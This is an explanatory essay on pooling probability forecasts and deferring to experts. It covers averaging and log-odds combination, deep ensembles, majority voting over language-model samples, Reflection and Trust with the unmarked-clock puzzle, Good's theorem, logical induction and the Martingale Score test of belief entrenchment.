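The average is a good choice for someone who has the three forecasts and no idea which model to trust. If they think each model is equally likely to have the right probability, their belief is 0.6, which recommends a forecast of 0.6 under any strictly proper loss. Someone who knows that the first model is usually the best has a different belief, and no guarantee gives them a reason to prefer the average.

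The first model's estimate of 0.18 also ignores what the other two forecasts might reveal. If the model treats them as evidence about the rain, it may no longer believe 0.9, and then its new belief recommends itself. That new belief could be 0.6, but nothing in the identity says it should be. (When one forecaster should defer to another is a matter for the next section.)

Under log loss, the average still beats a random member, by 0.10 if it rains and by 0.28 if it doesn't. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities gives a forecast of 0.64 and a gain of 0.16 either way. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) average the log-odds in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* because the gain then doesn't depend on the outcome. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives matching identities for a range of losses.

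### When a plain average is too timid

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example in which the right way to combine two forecasts depends on the evidence behind them. A coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and two experts must forecast tomorrow's toss. Each has seen one toss land heads, so each gives a 2/3 chance of heads. If they saw the same toss, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different tosses, it should be 3/4, because the coin has landed heads twice, but averaging the two forecasts still gives 2/3.

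Averaging can therefore spoil calibration. Each expert in the coin example is calibrated, but if they watch different tosses, their average is 2/3 only when both saw heads, and then the next toss lands heads three quarters of the time. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), Hora in 2004 and Ranjan and Gneiting in 2010 showed more generally that the plain average is underconfident.

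The usual fix is to push the average away from the prior, the probability that everyone started from. Suppose the three rain models, which gave 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, started from 0.5 and then received separate evidence, independent once we know whether it rains. The correct combination adds up their changes in log-odds, which gives 0.85, well above the average. Real forecasters share much of their evidence, so adding up all their changes usually pushes the result too far. Neyman reports that doubling the average log-odds has worked well on real forecasts, and here that gives 0.76.

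Averaging log-odds also gives more weight to confident denials than averaging probabilities does. In another of Neyman's examples, a monster is under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and the other under the second, and each gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04%. Averaging the probabilities gives the third bed about 50%, while averaging the log-odds gives it about 95%.

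Averaging can make predictions less confident, which is useful if the individual predictions are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work, reports that averaging overconfident forecasts can improve calibration, but that the average may still be overconfident if the forecasts are too alike.

### Errors that every member shares

If all three models say 0.9 and it stays dry, the variance is zero and the average has the same loss as each of them, 0.81. Averaging removes only the part of the error on which the members differ. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, write the expected squared error of an ensemble of E similar models as

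C + (S − C)/E,

where S is one member's expected squared error and C is the expected product of two members' errors on the same input. Adding members shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves C alone.

C seems to be large for forecasts by language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model in probability forecasts on 568 questions. If three forecasters have equally large errors that average zero and correlate at 0.77, averaging their forecasts cuts the squared error by about 15%. At a correlation of 0.2, which the paper treats as typical of people, the cut would be 53%. The comparison is rough because the figure for people comes from earlier work on other questions. Some of the correlation is also inevitable, because all the forecasts on a question are scored against the same uncertain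 event.

### From five networks to one larger one

The standard method for averaging neural networks is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. To build one, you train the same network several times on all the data with a proper loss, each time with new random starting weights and a new ordering of the examples, and average the probabilities. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using ten networks instead of one reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 18.7% and the log loss from 0.96 to 0.79.

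In their results, five networks achieved 88% of the reduction in Brier loss that ten did. The formula above predicts 89%, since the expected reduction with E networks is proportional to 1 − 1/E.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that deep ensembles remain the standard to beat for estimating uncertainty, but that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are calibrated. One would expect this if part of the benefit comes from averaging making overconfident predictions less confident. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble raised accuracy on one image test only from 55.8% to 57.5%, but cut the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.21. The gains also vary by field. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles of networks for graph data gave the right class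 less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with roughly 20% on classic image tests.

All of these comparisons are with a single network of the same size. Someone with enough compute to run four networks could instead run one bigger one. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared four copies of an image classifier with one wider network and got nearly identical Brier losses, about 0.084. The two approaches also tended to help on the same pictures, with a correlation of 0.81 between their per-picture improvements over a single small network.

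They also tested the common belief that disagreement among members is a special sign of unfamiliar inputs. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar pictures, but each member's predictions were also less confident there. At the same level of individual confidence, the members disagreed about as much on familiar pictures as on unfamiliar ones. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since training one large network to match them isn't always easy. But they found no reason to prefer an ensemble to a single model that performs equally well.

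*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves that an infinite ensemble of certain simple models, each with more parameters than it needs to fit its data, makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. These models combine random features that stay fixed during training, but real networks learn their features, so different members of an ensemble might learn different ones.

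### Ensembles of language models when text runs out

Recent work on language models is more favourable to ensembles, at least when training text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training to 200 million tokens, which the models could reread many times. They estimated that the log loss of a single, well-tuned model would approach 3.43 as the model grew without limit. The loss from averaging more and more 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for the ensemble. These limits are extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of three models already had a loss below 3.43. The best settings for the ensemble let each member overfit more than a lone model should, which makes sense if averaging removes much of the damage.

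Yang and colleagues found the same advantage with 100 million tokens. Four averaged models had a log loss 0.16 lower per token than one model of twice the width with the same training budget. Loss on new text was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose, but averaging reduced the rise. In their simplified mathematical model, the late growth in error comes entirely from variance between ensemble members, while the error they share stays bounded.

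Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied how this changes with model size, using families of public language models and small models they trained themselves. As models grow, their disagreement shrinks, but the error that the ensemble can't remove shrinks faster. In one family, making the models ten times larger would cut the disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%. If these trends continue, an ensemble must eventually beat a single model with the same total number of parameters. They present this as evidence against Abe and colleagues' conclusion. So far it is mostly a forecast, because most of the ensembles they measured still lost to the larger single model.

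Nobody seems to have explained why ensembles win in some of these results and larger models win in others. Data scarcity alone does not account for it, because the image classifiers of 2022 were also trained with many passes over a small dataset, and one wider network still matched an ensemble of four.

Ensembles built to save compute lose much of the benefit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that about 63% of the disagreement between members disappears if they share the first half of their training. Penalizing members for agreeing didn't help either, because it increased disagreement mostly by making each member worse.

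### Voting over sampled chains of thought

One can also combine several answers from a single language model. In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in one of the early results, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school maths rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples.

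The variance identity does not protect a vote. If two of three answers are wrong, a randomly chosen answer is right a third of the time and the majority is never right. What a vote does guarantee is that, with enough samples, it returns the model's own most frequent answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K independent samples do so with probability at least

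1 − (n − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2),

where n is the number of possible answers and γ is the lead of the most frequent one. With three possible answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, 200 samples are enough for 96%. The correct answer appears nowhere in this formula.

So voting has the same effect as reward training, but without changing the weights. If a model writes A 60% of the time, a vote over enough samples will almost always return A. By its own probabilities, a calibrated model is more likely to be right with the vote than with a single draw, just as it would be if it always wrote A.

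Whether accuracy rises depends on how the right answers are spread over the questions. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that a model that is right 75% of the time on a single try may gain, lose or stay the same as the votes increase. For yes-or-no questions, it is easy to construct each case:

| How a 75% average arises | Accuracy with very many votes |
|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time on every question | 100% |
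| Always right on 75% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 75% |
| Always right on 60% of questions, right 37.5% of the time on the rest | 60% |

Marking two answers per question helps to tell these cases apart. Both answers would be right on about 56% of questions in the first case, 75% in the second and 66% in the third. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses this to derive upper and lower bounds on accuracy for any number of votes.

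Strong models have little left to gain on easy tests. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 98% to 99.6% by sampling 15 chains, which took about 15 times the compute. A second model picked the most consistent answer, so this was not strictly a vote. Loo considers the extra sampling wasteful. It removed four fifths of the remaining errors, though that is at most eight problems.

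Voting can do harm on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on graduate-level science questions. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, for the two small models tested in that comparison, the vote was less likely than a single sample to be right on 57% and 66% of the questions. Overall accuracy didn't necessarily fall, because a question that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose only 10 percentage points, while one that it gets right 60% of the time can gain 40.

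*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* tested whether reasoning makes voting less useful, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made errors rarer. Averaged over the comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy with or without reasoning.

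The same paper tried to do better by giving more weight to confident samples. In 280 combinations of method, model and test, no weighted vote reliably beat a plain majority, mainly because weighting so rarely changed the winner. (Whether agreement among the samples is itself a good sign of correctness comes up again with self-checks.)

### Why different models are a different kind of pool

Taking more samples from one model can only make its most likely answer more certain to win the vote. Another model may have a different most likely answer, so pooling answers from different models can correct a mistake that the first model makes every time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that the errors of repeated samples from one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. A vote over three answers was right 2.7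 percentage points more often when the answers came from a mix of models than when they all came from one.

The models need to be similarly accurate for voting to help. When Chen took every trio from 15 models of mixed quality, the majority was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same in a vote among 15 models, which was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

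Separately trained copies of one model fall somewhere in between. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) pooled several training runs and found no clear gain over the best run's own vote. In *Adapter Thickets* (2026), a vote over several separately trained adapters beat a vote over one fully trained adapter by 3.3 points. It beat a vote over the untrained base model by only 0.7, so the fully trained adapter did worse at voting than the model it started from. Training on correct answers had apparently removed the variety that a vote needs. (Training a model on the vote's own winners is a later topic.)

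A vote among models can't select a correct answer that none of them gives. Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%, which caps any vote among them at 94.8%. The marking program may have wrongly rejected some correct answers. The best of Chen's models scored only 83.6%, while Loo had measured 98% for an older model on the same benchmark, using a language model as the marker. The format of the questions also matters. When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one is likely to guess right. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model missed, but with the options removed, all the models failed on 10 of 79.

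*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same mistake if they are individually accurate, or if they share a developer or an architecture. The models accurate enough to include in an average therefore tend to be the ones whose answers add the least to each other.

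## The unmarked clock and forecasters who doubt themselves

A forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and then hears that a colleague gives it 0.3. If the colleague knows everything the forecaster knows and more, the obvious response is to switch to 0.3. Philosophers call this rule Reflection. Let L stand for the listener's probabilities and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. Then for any claim q,

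L(q | P(q) = t) = t.

A listener who learns that the expert gives q a probability of t should also give q a probability of t. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this form in which the expert is one's own future self. Under this rule, someone who knows that they will give q a probability of 0.3 tomorrow should give it 0.3 today. The "expert" can also be impersonal, such as the probability that one's evidence supports.

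Your future self can be a poor expert because you may have forgotten things by then. If it is raining now and you will have forgotten this in a year, your uncertainty then is no reason to be uncertain today. In *Reflection and disagreement*, Elga (2007) handles such cases by treating an adviser as a "guru", which roughly means believing what you expect she would believe if she had your extra evidence.

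Self-doubt causes a deeper problem. It turns out that nobody can follow Reflection with a self-doubting expert.

### A clock without marks

The philosopher Timothy Williamson devised a small model of a person who is unsure what their own evidence supports, and Elga and others took it up. The person looks at a clock with no marks on its face, whose hand jumps from one minute to the next. *A modesty proposal* (Carr 2019) uses a version with 720 positions. When the hand is at 4:21, the viewer can see only that it is at 4:20, 4:21 or 4:22, so the rational belief gives each of these a probability of 1/3. In general, when the hand is at position i, the rational belief gives 1/3 each to i−1, i and i+1. The viewer knows that their eyesight works this way.

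Now take the claim that the hand is at 4:20 or 4:22.

| Actual position | Rational probability of "4:20 or 4:22" | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| 4:19 | 1/3 | No |
| 4:20 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 4:21 | 2/3 | No |
| 4:22 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 4:23 | 1/3 | No |
| Anywhere else | 0 | No |

When the hand is at 4:21, the viewer should give the claim a probability of 2/3. But 2/3 is the rational probability only at 4:21, where the claim is false, and the viewer can work this out. They think there is a 2/3 chance that the hand is at 4:20 or 4:22, where the rational probability would be 1/3. So they think their 2/3 is probably too high and certainly not too low.

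The viewer at 4:21 expects a Brier loss of 0.22 from stating 2/3, and no other fixed number has a lower expected loss, so the belief is immodest in Lewis's sense. Another policy is to state whatever probability is rational given where the hand is. This means giving 2/3 to a false claim if the hand is at 4:21, and 1/3 to a true one if it is at 4:20 or 4:22, so the loss is 0.44 in every case. The viewer therefore expects twice the loss from this policy as from stating 2/3, even though 2/3 is the rational probability at 4:21.

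### Why Reflection fails

The clock violates Reflection. Anyone who knows how the clock works and learns that the rational probability of "4:20 or 4:22" is 2/3 can infer that the hand is at 4:21, so they should assign that claim probability 0 instead of 2/3.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that the same thing happens with every expert who doubts itself. Let q be the claim that the expert has a particular set of probabilities. A listener who learns q should be certain of it. But if the expert has those probabilities and doubts itself, it gives q a probability below 1, and Reflection requires the listener to adopt that number. So a listener cannot satisfy Reflection while leaving open the possibility that the expert doubts itself.

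The listener has learned something that the expert did not know, namely which probabilities are the expert's. Elga's repair, New Reflection, gives the expert the same information before the listener defers:

L(q | P is ρ) = ρ(q | P is ρ),

where ρ is a particular set of probabilities. In the clock, we take the belief that is rational at 4:21 and add the information that it is the rational one. The result is certainty that the hand is at 4:21, which is also what the listener concludes. New Reflection holds at every position.

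### An expert who is always wrong

New Reflection doesn't require the expert's probabilities to be good before the correction. Dorst's *Evidence* illustrates the problem with two excessively polite people, Sybil and Phan. They have the same evidence, and both know that exactly one of them, the diligent one, has the beliefs it supports. Each is 90% confident that the other is the diligent one.

The evidence supports a belief that gives the truth only 10%, whichever of them is diligent. Yet New Reflection holds, because on learning that Sybil is the diligent one, both would be certain that she is. If someone offers them a one-dollar bet at even odds on either person, acting on the supported belief always loses the dollar, and they know this in advance. The supported belief always has a Brier loss of 0.81, while a belief of one half would have a loss of 0.25.

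A listener who knows to reverse such an expert's verdicts can still learn from it, but that is a strange way to defer to an expert. Dorst concludes that no acceptable theory of rational belief can allow this case.

The clock has the same defect. A viewer at 4:21 is certain that the claim "it is 4:20 or 4:22" is true exactly when its rational probability is below one half. The viewer expects to gain 33 cents by taking an even one-dollar bet on the claim, but expects to lose 33 cents by following the policy of betting only when the rational probability is above one half. Under that policy, the viewer would bet only at 4:21, when the claim is false.

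### Learning a minimum instead of an exact value

Dorst's alternative to Reflection, called Trust, is

L(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t.

A listener who learns that the expert gives q *at least* t should also give it at least t. (This is the simplest form. The full principle applies the same rule after the listener learns any further fact.)

The inequality matters because learning an exact value can count against the claim. If experts tend to give higher probabilities to truths, learning that the expert gives exactly 0.5 counts against the claim because it rules out higher values such as 0.9. Learning that the expert gives at least 0.5 rules out only lower values, so it can't count against the claim in this way.

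A self-doubting expert can pass this test. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.9 probability of rain whenever rain is coming, and 0.2 whenever it isn't. When rain is coming, someone with the right belief still gives 0.1 to the possibility that it will stay dry and the right number is 0.2, so they are unsure of their own 0.9. A listener who starts at 0.5 and learns that the evidence supports 0.9 should become certain of rain. This violates Reflection, which requires exactly 0.9, but satisfies Trust, which requires at least 0.9. Deferring is also better than staying at 0.5, because the supported probability has a Brier loss of at most 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the listener's 0.5.

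Trust also limits how far self-doubt can go. If someone gives probability s to the claim that the right probability of rain is at least t, their own probability of rain must be at least s × t. For example, someone who is 90% sure that they should be at least 90% confident of rain must be at least 81% confident of it. Someone who is only 10% confident of rain can give a probability of at most 1/9 to the claim that they should be at least 90% confident.

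But the clock example violates Trust as well as Reflection. Someone who learns that the rational probability of "4:20 or 4:22" is at least 2/3 should give that claim probability 0. Dorst attributes the conflict to the example rather than to Trust. He proves that under Trust, anyone who should be certain of something should also be certain that they should be certain of it. The example breaks this rule. At 4:21, the viewer should be certain that the hand isn't at 4:23, but they give probability 1/3 to its being at 4:22, and if it were there, they shouldn't be certain that it isn't at 4:23.

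Someone who finds the clock convincing can turn this argument around and count the conflict against Trust. Williamson used the clock to attack a similar principle about knowledge, that whoever knows something is in a position to know that they know it. Dorst's best reply is the bet, since it is hard to see why anyone should follow their evidence if they know that doing so can only lose them money.

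### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and his colleagues then asked what deference is for, and proposed that a listener defers to an expert if, for every decision, the listener would rather let the expert's probabilities determine the choice than choose an option themselves. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

Dorst had conjectured that Trust amounts to the same thing, but the joint paper contains a counterexample. A bet pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three possibilities is true. The listener assigns them probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and so expects to lose 0.26 by taking the bet. Every belief the expert might have favours taking it, so the listener has a reason not to let the expert decide, despite satisfying Trust.

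The solution is to apply the rule to estimates of any quantity X, such as the payoff of a bet or the amount of rain. Total Trust says that

E_L(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t,

where E_L and E_P are the listener's and the expert's estimates. The main theorem is that a listener totally trusts an expert if and only if they expect to do at least as well by letting the expert make any decision as by picking any particular option.

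It is easy to see why failures of Total Trust lead to bad decisions. Suppose that when the expert's estimate of X is at least 10, the listener's is only 8. Offer a choice between receiving X and receiving a fixed sum just under 10. The expert takes X whenever their estimate is at least 10, and on those occasions the listener expects only 8. The listener would rather take the fixed sum every time. (The sum must be close enough to 10 that the expert prefers it in all other cases.)

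For the converse, take a choice between two options, X and Y. The expert picks X when their estimate of X − Y is at least 0. Under Total Trust, a listener who learns this also expects X to be at least as good as Y. The same holds with X and Y swapped, so whichever option the expert picks, the listener expects it to be at least as good as the other. The proof for more than two options is longer.

Dorst and colleagues also work out what an expert must be like for total trust to be possible. Each belief that the expert might have must be a weighted average of what the expert would believe on learning that this belief was the right one and the rival beliefs that the expert thinks might be right. At 4:21, the viewer's rival beliefs are those that are rational at 4:20 and 4:22. The first gives some probability to 4:19 and the second to 4:23. The viewer has ruled out both times, so neither rival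 can be part of the average, and only certainty that the hand is at 4:21 is left. The viewer is not certain, so the clock case does not meet the condition.

A further theorem connects these decisions to accuracy. A listener totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if they expect the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as their own under *every* strictly proper measure. An expert who does better on one measure, such as the Brier score, can still make bets the listener would reject. Suppose the listener gives a claim 0.4 and expects the expert to say either 0.9 or 0.4, with equal chances. The listener thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true if the expert says 0.9, and certainly false if the expert says 0.4. The expert's expected Brier loss is then 0.165, which is better than the listener's 0.24. But an expert who says 0.9 would pay 85 cents for a ticket worth a dollar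 if the claim is true. The listener would value that ticket at only 80 cents and would not want the expert to buy it.

### When Alice says 75%

People usually defer to an expert on some questions but not others. A weather forecaster is worth trusting about rain, but not about how long to keep old bananas. Reflection and Total Trust are equivalent if the listener defers on every question and the expert has no self-doubt. If the listener defers on only one question, the two can differ even when the expert has no self-doubt.

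For example, a forecaster, Alice, always gives rain a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%, and a listener who hasn't heard her forecast gives it 40%. It always rains when Alice says 100%, and it rains 70% of the time when she says 75%, which she says five times as often. So out of six forecasts of at least 75%, the listener expects an average of 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 rainy days, which is exactly 75%. If her low forecasts also pass the matching test, the listener totally trusts Alice about rain. But when she says 75%, the listener should still believe 70%, because she is slightly overconfident at that level.

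We can check this with a ticket that costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. The listener wouldn't buy it with a 40% chance of rain. Alice would buy it on all six days, spending $4.32 to win $4.50 on average, a gain of 18 cents. A listener who decides after hearing her forecast would buy it only on the day she says 100%, gaining 28 cents. Letting Alice decide is better than ignoring her, but correcting her forecast is better still, whereas under Reflection her forecast would need no correction.

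Some of the people who proved the theorem give the example of an AI researcher who assigns a 70% probability to artificial general intelligence within three years, and a 20% probability to certain colleagues having better judgment. The researcher already took this doubt into account in arriving at 70%, so the doubt alone is no reason to stop deferring to them. The same people also connect the theorem to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. The theorem covers experts who want the same things as the listener and differ only in their probabilities. It doesn't yet cover handing decisions to a system with different goals, or to one that has no goals in any natural sense.

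### Whether an ideal believer can doubt itself

All of this assumes that self-doubt can be rational, which some philosophers deny. Carr supports the assumption with the example of Jane, who assigns a hypothesis a probability of 0.5. A reliable friend then tells her that her tea almost certainly contained "agnosticillin", an imaginary drug that makes people's beliefs too strong or too weak for their evidence without their noticing. In fact, the tea was fine and her 0.5 is perfectly rational, but it still seems that she should doubt that it is.

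Dorst argues from disagreement. Two people with the same evidence look at two spoons. One is confident that the top spoon is longer, and the other, who is equally competent, is not. If the first person were certain what the evidence supports, the disagreement would show only that the other had misjudged it, and would be no reason to reconsider. Most philosophers think that it is some reason. Michael Titelbaum, who holds that rational people should be certain what they ought to think, can reply that someone who has reasoned correctly may keep their view. Dorst lists Declan Smithies, Bernhard Salow and Daniel Greco on the same side. (Salow later co-wrote the theory of deference to self-doubting experts.)

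The study of accuracy seems to support certainty. One school holds that rational belief is whatever pursues accuracy most effectively. Carr points out that an ideal believer who knows the rules for pursuing accuracy could deduce which starting beliefs are rational and how to revise them. Such a believer could still doubt what their evidence is, but an argument by Miriam Schoenfield seems to rule out that doubt too. Each position of the unmarked clock's hand produces different evidence. One possible policy is to become certain that the hand is at 4:21 whenever one has the evidence that 4:21 produces, and to do the same for every other position. This policy is always right, so no measure of accuracy can rank another above it. But it seems absurd to recommend it to someone who can't tell 4:21 from 4:22.

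Carr traces this result to an inconsistency in the standard framework. It grades a belief at every position of the hand, even where the viewer would not hold it, but grades a response to evidence only at positions where the viewer would have that evidence. Carr's alternative grades both at every position, so the response to the 4:21 evidence is also graded at 4:20 and 4:22. If all combinations of position and evidence start out equally likely, the response with the best expected accuracy gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3, and self-doubt is rational again.

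This shows that self-doubt is compatible with the pursuit of accuracy, but not that accuracy requires it. Carr says that other choices within the same framework would restore certainty. The combinations are also hard to interpret. One of them puts the hand at 4:20 while the viewer has the evidence of 4:21, which the rules of the clock forbid.

Such combinations would be ordinary if eyesight made random errors. Suppose the viewer's impression is equally likely to be a minute early, exactly right or a minute late. Someone with an impression of 4:21 should still give probability 1/3 to each of 4:20, 4:21 and 4:22. But "4:20 or 4:22" is then true two thirds of the time when the viewer gives it 2/3, and Reflection holds. Since the viewer knows their own impression, they also know which belief it supports. The original puzzle depends on the rational belief always being centred exactly on the hand,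 so that a viewer who noticed where their own belief was centred could work out the time. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* makes a related objection, arguing that ideal believers are subject only to random error and that the clock is therefore no argument against Reflection.

Random error doesn't remove Jane's doubt, however. She knows that her probability is 0.5, and what she doubts is whether her evidence supports it.

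## When longer reasoning moves the answer predictably

Someone who doubts their own probabilities will often want to think for longer, which is compatible with immodesty, as in the earlier garden gauge example. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7, has some charts left to study, and expects to end up at either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. Its expected Brier loss is 0.21 now. After studying the charts, it would be 0.09 or 0.25, an average of 0.17, so the forecaster expects to do better by studying them. But if it has to announce a probability now, it still expects 0.7 to score best, because announcing either 0.9 or 0.5 would have an expected loss of 0.25.

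The expected gain of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance the forecast will move. For any rational believer, the expected squared change in belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this identity to test language models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*.

If the forecaster instead expected to end at 0.9 or 0.7, and trusted those later beliefs, it should move to 0.8 before seeing the charts. It would think rain is 90% likely in one case and 70% likely in the other, and so 80% likely overall.

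This requirement, that the average of one's possible later beliefs equal one's present belief, is called the martingale property. It follows from Reflection when the expert is one's later self, so it doesn't apply to people who expect to forget things or reason badly. It constrains only the average, so a forecaster whose belief is now 0.9 can be 91% sure that it will rise to 0.98, as long as the forecaster also expects a 9% chance that it will fall to 0.1.

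### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of the forecaster's reason for studying the charts. If evidence is free, someone who will respond to it rationally never expects to do worse by looking at it before deciding, and expects to do better if some possible result would change their choice.

For example, suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. A forecaster that puts the probability of rain at 0.7 gains 10 cents on average by buying the ticket now. If it studies the charts first, its estimate is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.5. It will buy the ticket at 0.9, for an expected gain of 30 cents, and decline it at 0.5, so studying first gives it an average gain of 15 cents.

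The proof starts with the option that looks best now, which will still be available after the evidence comes in. By the martingale property, its expected value, averaged over the possible results, is the same as it is now. After each result, the decision-maker takes either that option or one that then looks better, so the average expected value of the choice cannot fall.

Good's theorem assumes that people can tell which evidence they have received. This assumption fails for the unmarked clock. Someone who looks at the clock and follows their evidence will take an even bet on "4:20 or 4:22" only when the bet will lose, so they would do better not to look.

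### Reasoners who haven't finished thinking

Thinking for longer can serve as evidence even though it adds no new facts about the world. Standard probability theory gives it no value, because the theory assumes that a rational believer already assigns the right probability to everything that follows from what they know. Such a believer would be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2. A language model working through a maths problem doesn't meet that assumption.

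*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets an ideal for reasoners with limited computation. It treats probabilities as prices, so a reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 0.5 must buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Roughly, the reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that a computer program can meet this standard.

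If a trader could see that the price of some kind of statement would rise from 0.7 to 0.8 as the reasoner thought for longer, the trader could profit repeatedly by buying now and selling later. In the long run, then, a logical inductor's present price matches what it expects its later price to be, which is the martingale property. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that this property alone is a weak condition. A reasoner at 0.5 might expect to become certain that the statement is false if it is true, and certain that it is true if it is false. Its later beliefs would average 0.5, as the property requires, but each would have a Brier loss of 1, the worst possible.

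The self-trust theorem rules this out. For a logical inductor, roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

This has the same form as Dorst's Trust, with φ as the statement and one's later self as the expert. The exact theorem is weaker because of statements such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.8". A reasoner who learned that its later probability would be above 0.8 could conclude that the sentence was false. The theorem therefore covers only reasoners whose information about their later beliefs is slightly blurred.

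Logical inductors satisfy all this only in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that convergence may be slow and that their algorithm wastes resources. The theorem describes good reasoning over an endless series of questions, so it doesn't limit how far a model's belief may drift on any particular one.

### The Martingale Score

Researchers have used the martingale property to test language models since at least 2024, when *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes) applied it to learning from examples in a prompt. The paper concluded that the models of the time did not learn from examples as a Bayesian would. For example, the order of the examples mattered when it should not have.

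He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the test on reasoning itself. They had models reason step by step about a yes-or-no question, measured the belief that the text expressed after each step, and fitted a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error.

The score is the slope M, which is zero if the martingale property holds. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1, a belief of 0.8 gains on average 0.06 more per step than a belief of 0.2.

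They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on questions from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and the records of a machine learning conference, where the model had to decide whether to accept a paper. Each model worked with no special prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief, giving 54 combinations of model, question source and prompt.

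| Questions | Positive scores | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 |
| ChangeMyView (Reddit) | 18 of 18 | 0.103 |
| Paper acceptance | 15 of 18 | 0.086 |

Of the 54 scores, 51 are positive, and 48 of those are statistically significant. The three negative scores all come from paper acceptance with the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, where one would expect the most entrenchment. The reported average for paper acceptance seems to omit the minus signs. With them, the published scores average 0.057.

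The scores are small, but they are per step. If a slope of 0.037 held for ten steps, a gap of 0.2 between the beliefs on two questions would widen to 0.29. The prompts also had the expected effect on forecasting, which counts in favour of the measure. The average score there was 0.018 with the critical prompt, 0.031 with none and 0.062 with the one-sided prompt. Entrenchment was lower when two copies of a model debated each other. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

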